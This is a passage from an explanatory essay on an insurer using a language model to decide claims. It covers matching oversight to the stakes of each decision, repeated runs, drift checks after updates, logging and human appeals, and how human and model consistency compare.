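| Pay a small claim | The insurer loses a little money | The model's verdict, with an audit of a sample |
| Refuse a small claim | A customer loses money but can get it back | The same verdict from repeated runs, with an appeal to a person |
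| Refuse a large claim, or one that leaves somebody without a usable home | Hardship that a later payment may not repair | A person's decision, made before they see the model's |
| Accuse a customer of fraud | A damaged reputation, and perhaps no cover elsewhere | A person's investigation, which the model's output may prompt but not settle |

Staff could not prove that they meet a limit of one in 10,000 either, and reviewers miss many errors. But a person can phone the family to ask whether the heating works, and an update will not change all staff members' judgement overnight. Abbas and colleagues make a similar distinction in customer support: a model may draft an explanation of a refund but needs a separate check before it issues the refund.

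Repeating a request is a cheap way to find borderline claims. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a test in which an automated grader marked the same answers five times. On one set of answers, about 3 per cent of its verdicts changed, all on answers that the grader gave a nearly even chance of meeting the standard. The insurer's example claim, which the model pays 66.5 per cent of the time and refuses 24.5 per cent of the time, is similarly uncertain. If the insurer ran it three times and acted only on a unanimous verdict, the model would pay the claim 29 per cent of the time, refuse it 1.5 per cent of the time and otherwise leave it to staff. Running every claim three times would raise the insurer's bill from about $3 a day to $9. It would not catch the burst-pipe refusals, though, because the updated model gives the same wrong answer each time.

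To catch a shift in scores, the insurer should rescore its old test claims after every known or suspected change and choose the threshold again. It might pick the lowest score above which at least 98 per cent of claims are valid. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives an example of when to act, based on a fixed set of texts that people have already labelled. Agreement between the model and the people, corrected for chance, starts at 0.61. A fall to 0.58 after a model update is acceptable, but a fall to 0.53 after a change in numerical precision triggers a warning and new settings. The insurer would have to set its own limits from its null tests.

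Besides the version and settings, the insurer's log should name the service that carried each request. Suzuki found that the text of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers varied on 31 of 70 requests through Anthropic's own API but on only two through Amazon's service, with the same version and settings. The logged answer matters if a customer appeals a year later, because the model may by then give a different answer or no longer exist.

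The appeal should go to a person who can see the original claim and has the power to pay it. Sending the claim back to the same model mainly tests whether it gives the same answer again, and a different model may share the error.

### Are people any steadier?

One could object that this holds the model to a standard people don't meet. Clerks disagree with each other, and the same clerk may be stricter on some days than on others. Landon and colleagues chose their hospital cases partly because doctors are known to handle them differently.

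Research on labelling supports the objection. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people judged whether sentences from research papers were annoying, and 80 of the sentences were secretly repeated. One person labelled 61 of these the same way both times, and the other 67. The second person also found 5.6 per cent of one group of recent sentences annoying in the first batch and 10.0 per cent in the second, which they labelled on a different day. In *Beyond frequency measures* (2026), experts who judged whether scientific terms had changed their meaning agreed with each other no more than they agreed with language models. In the ChatGPT study by Kirgis and colleagues, the two human graders' scores had a correlation of only 0.41, and each grader agreed more closely with the automated grader than with the other person.

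These were subjective tasks, and deciding whether a policy covers a burst pipe should leave less room for personal judgement. But the results show that the insurer can't assume its staff are consistent and only the model varies. It should test staff too, by giving them some of the same claims twice.

*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* acknowledges that doctors reach different conclusions but says that they can explain their reasoning and put the variation in context. Models write explanations too, but in Suzuki's results the evidence they gave often changed when the verdict did not, which is a reason not to rely on the explanations.

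I find the difference in how errors spread more convincing, although human errors are not fully independent either.

A manager who sends all ten clerks a mistaken memo about burst pipes will cause the same wave of refusals as a bad update. But the insurer wrote the memo and knows when it went out, which may not be true of an update. A shared error in a model is easier to correct than ten clerks' separate habits, because once staff find it, they can stop it with a single change and use the log to identify the claims to reopen.

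A model that drifts can therefore still be the better choice. If staff would decide 90 per cent of claims correctly and the model decides 95 per cent correctly, the model makes 50 fewer errors a day, or 18,250 fewer a year. An update that adds 3 percentage points to the error rate for 30 days causes 900 extra errors, which cancels about a twentieth of that advantage. An update that added 30 points would cause 300 extra errors a day and cancel the whole year's advantage in 61 days. The model would keep most of its advantage only if somebody noticed such a failure well before then.

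Comparing the total errors made by staff and by the model also assumes that the errors are equally serious. If staff mostly overpay small claims and the updated model refuses families who have lost their homes, the model's lower total is a poor reason to prefer it. The insurer also has to test both on the same recent claims, because a model that made fewer errors than staff in March may not do so after a flood. For claims such as broken windows, where mistakes are small and can be corrected on appeal, an imperfect model that pays the same day may well serve customers better than a careful clerk with a three-week backlog.
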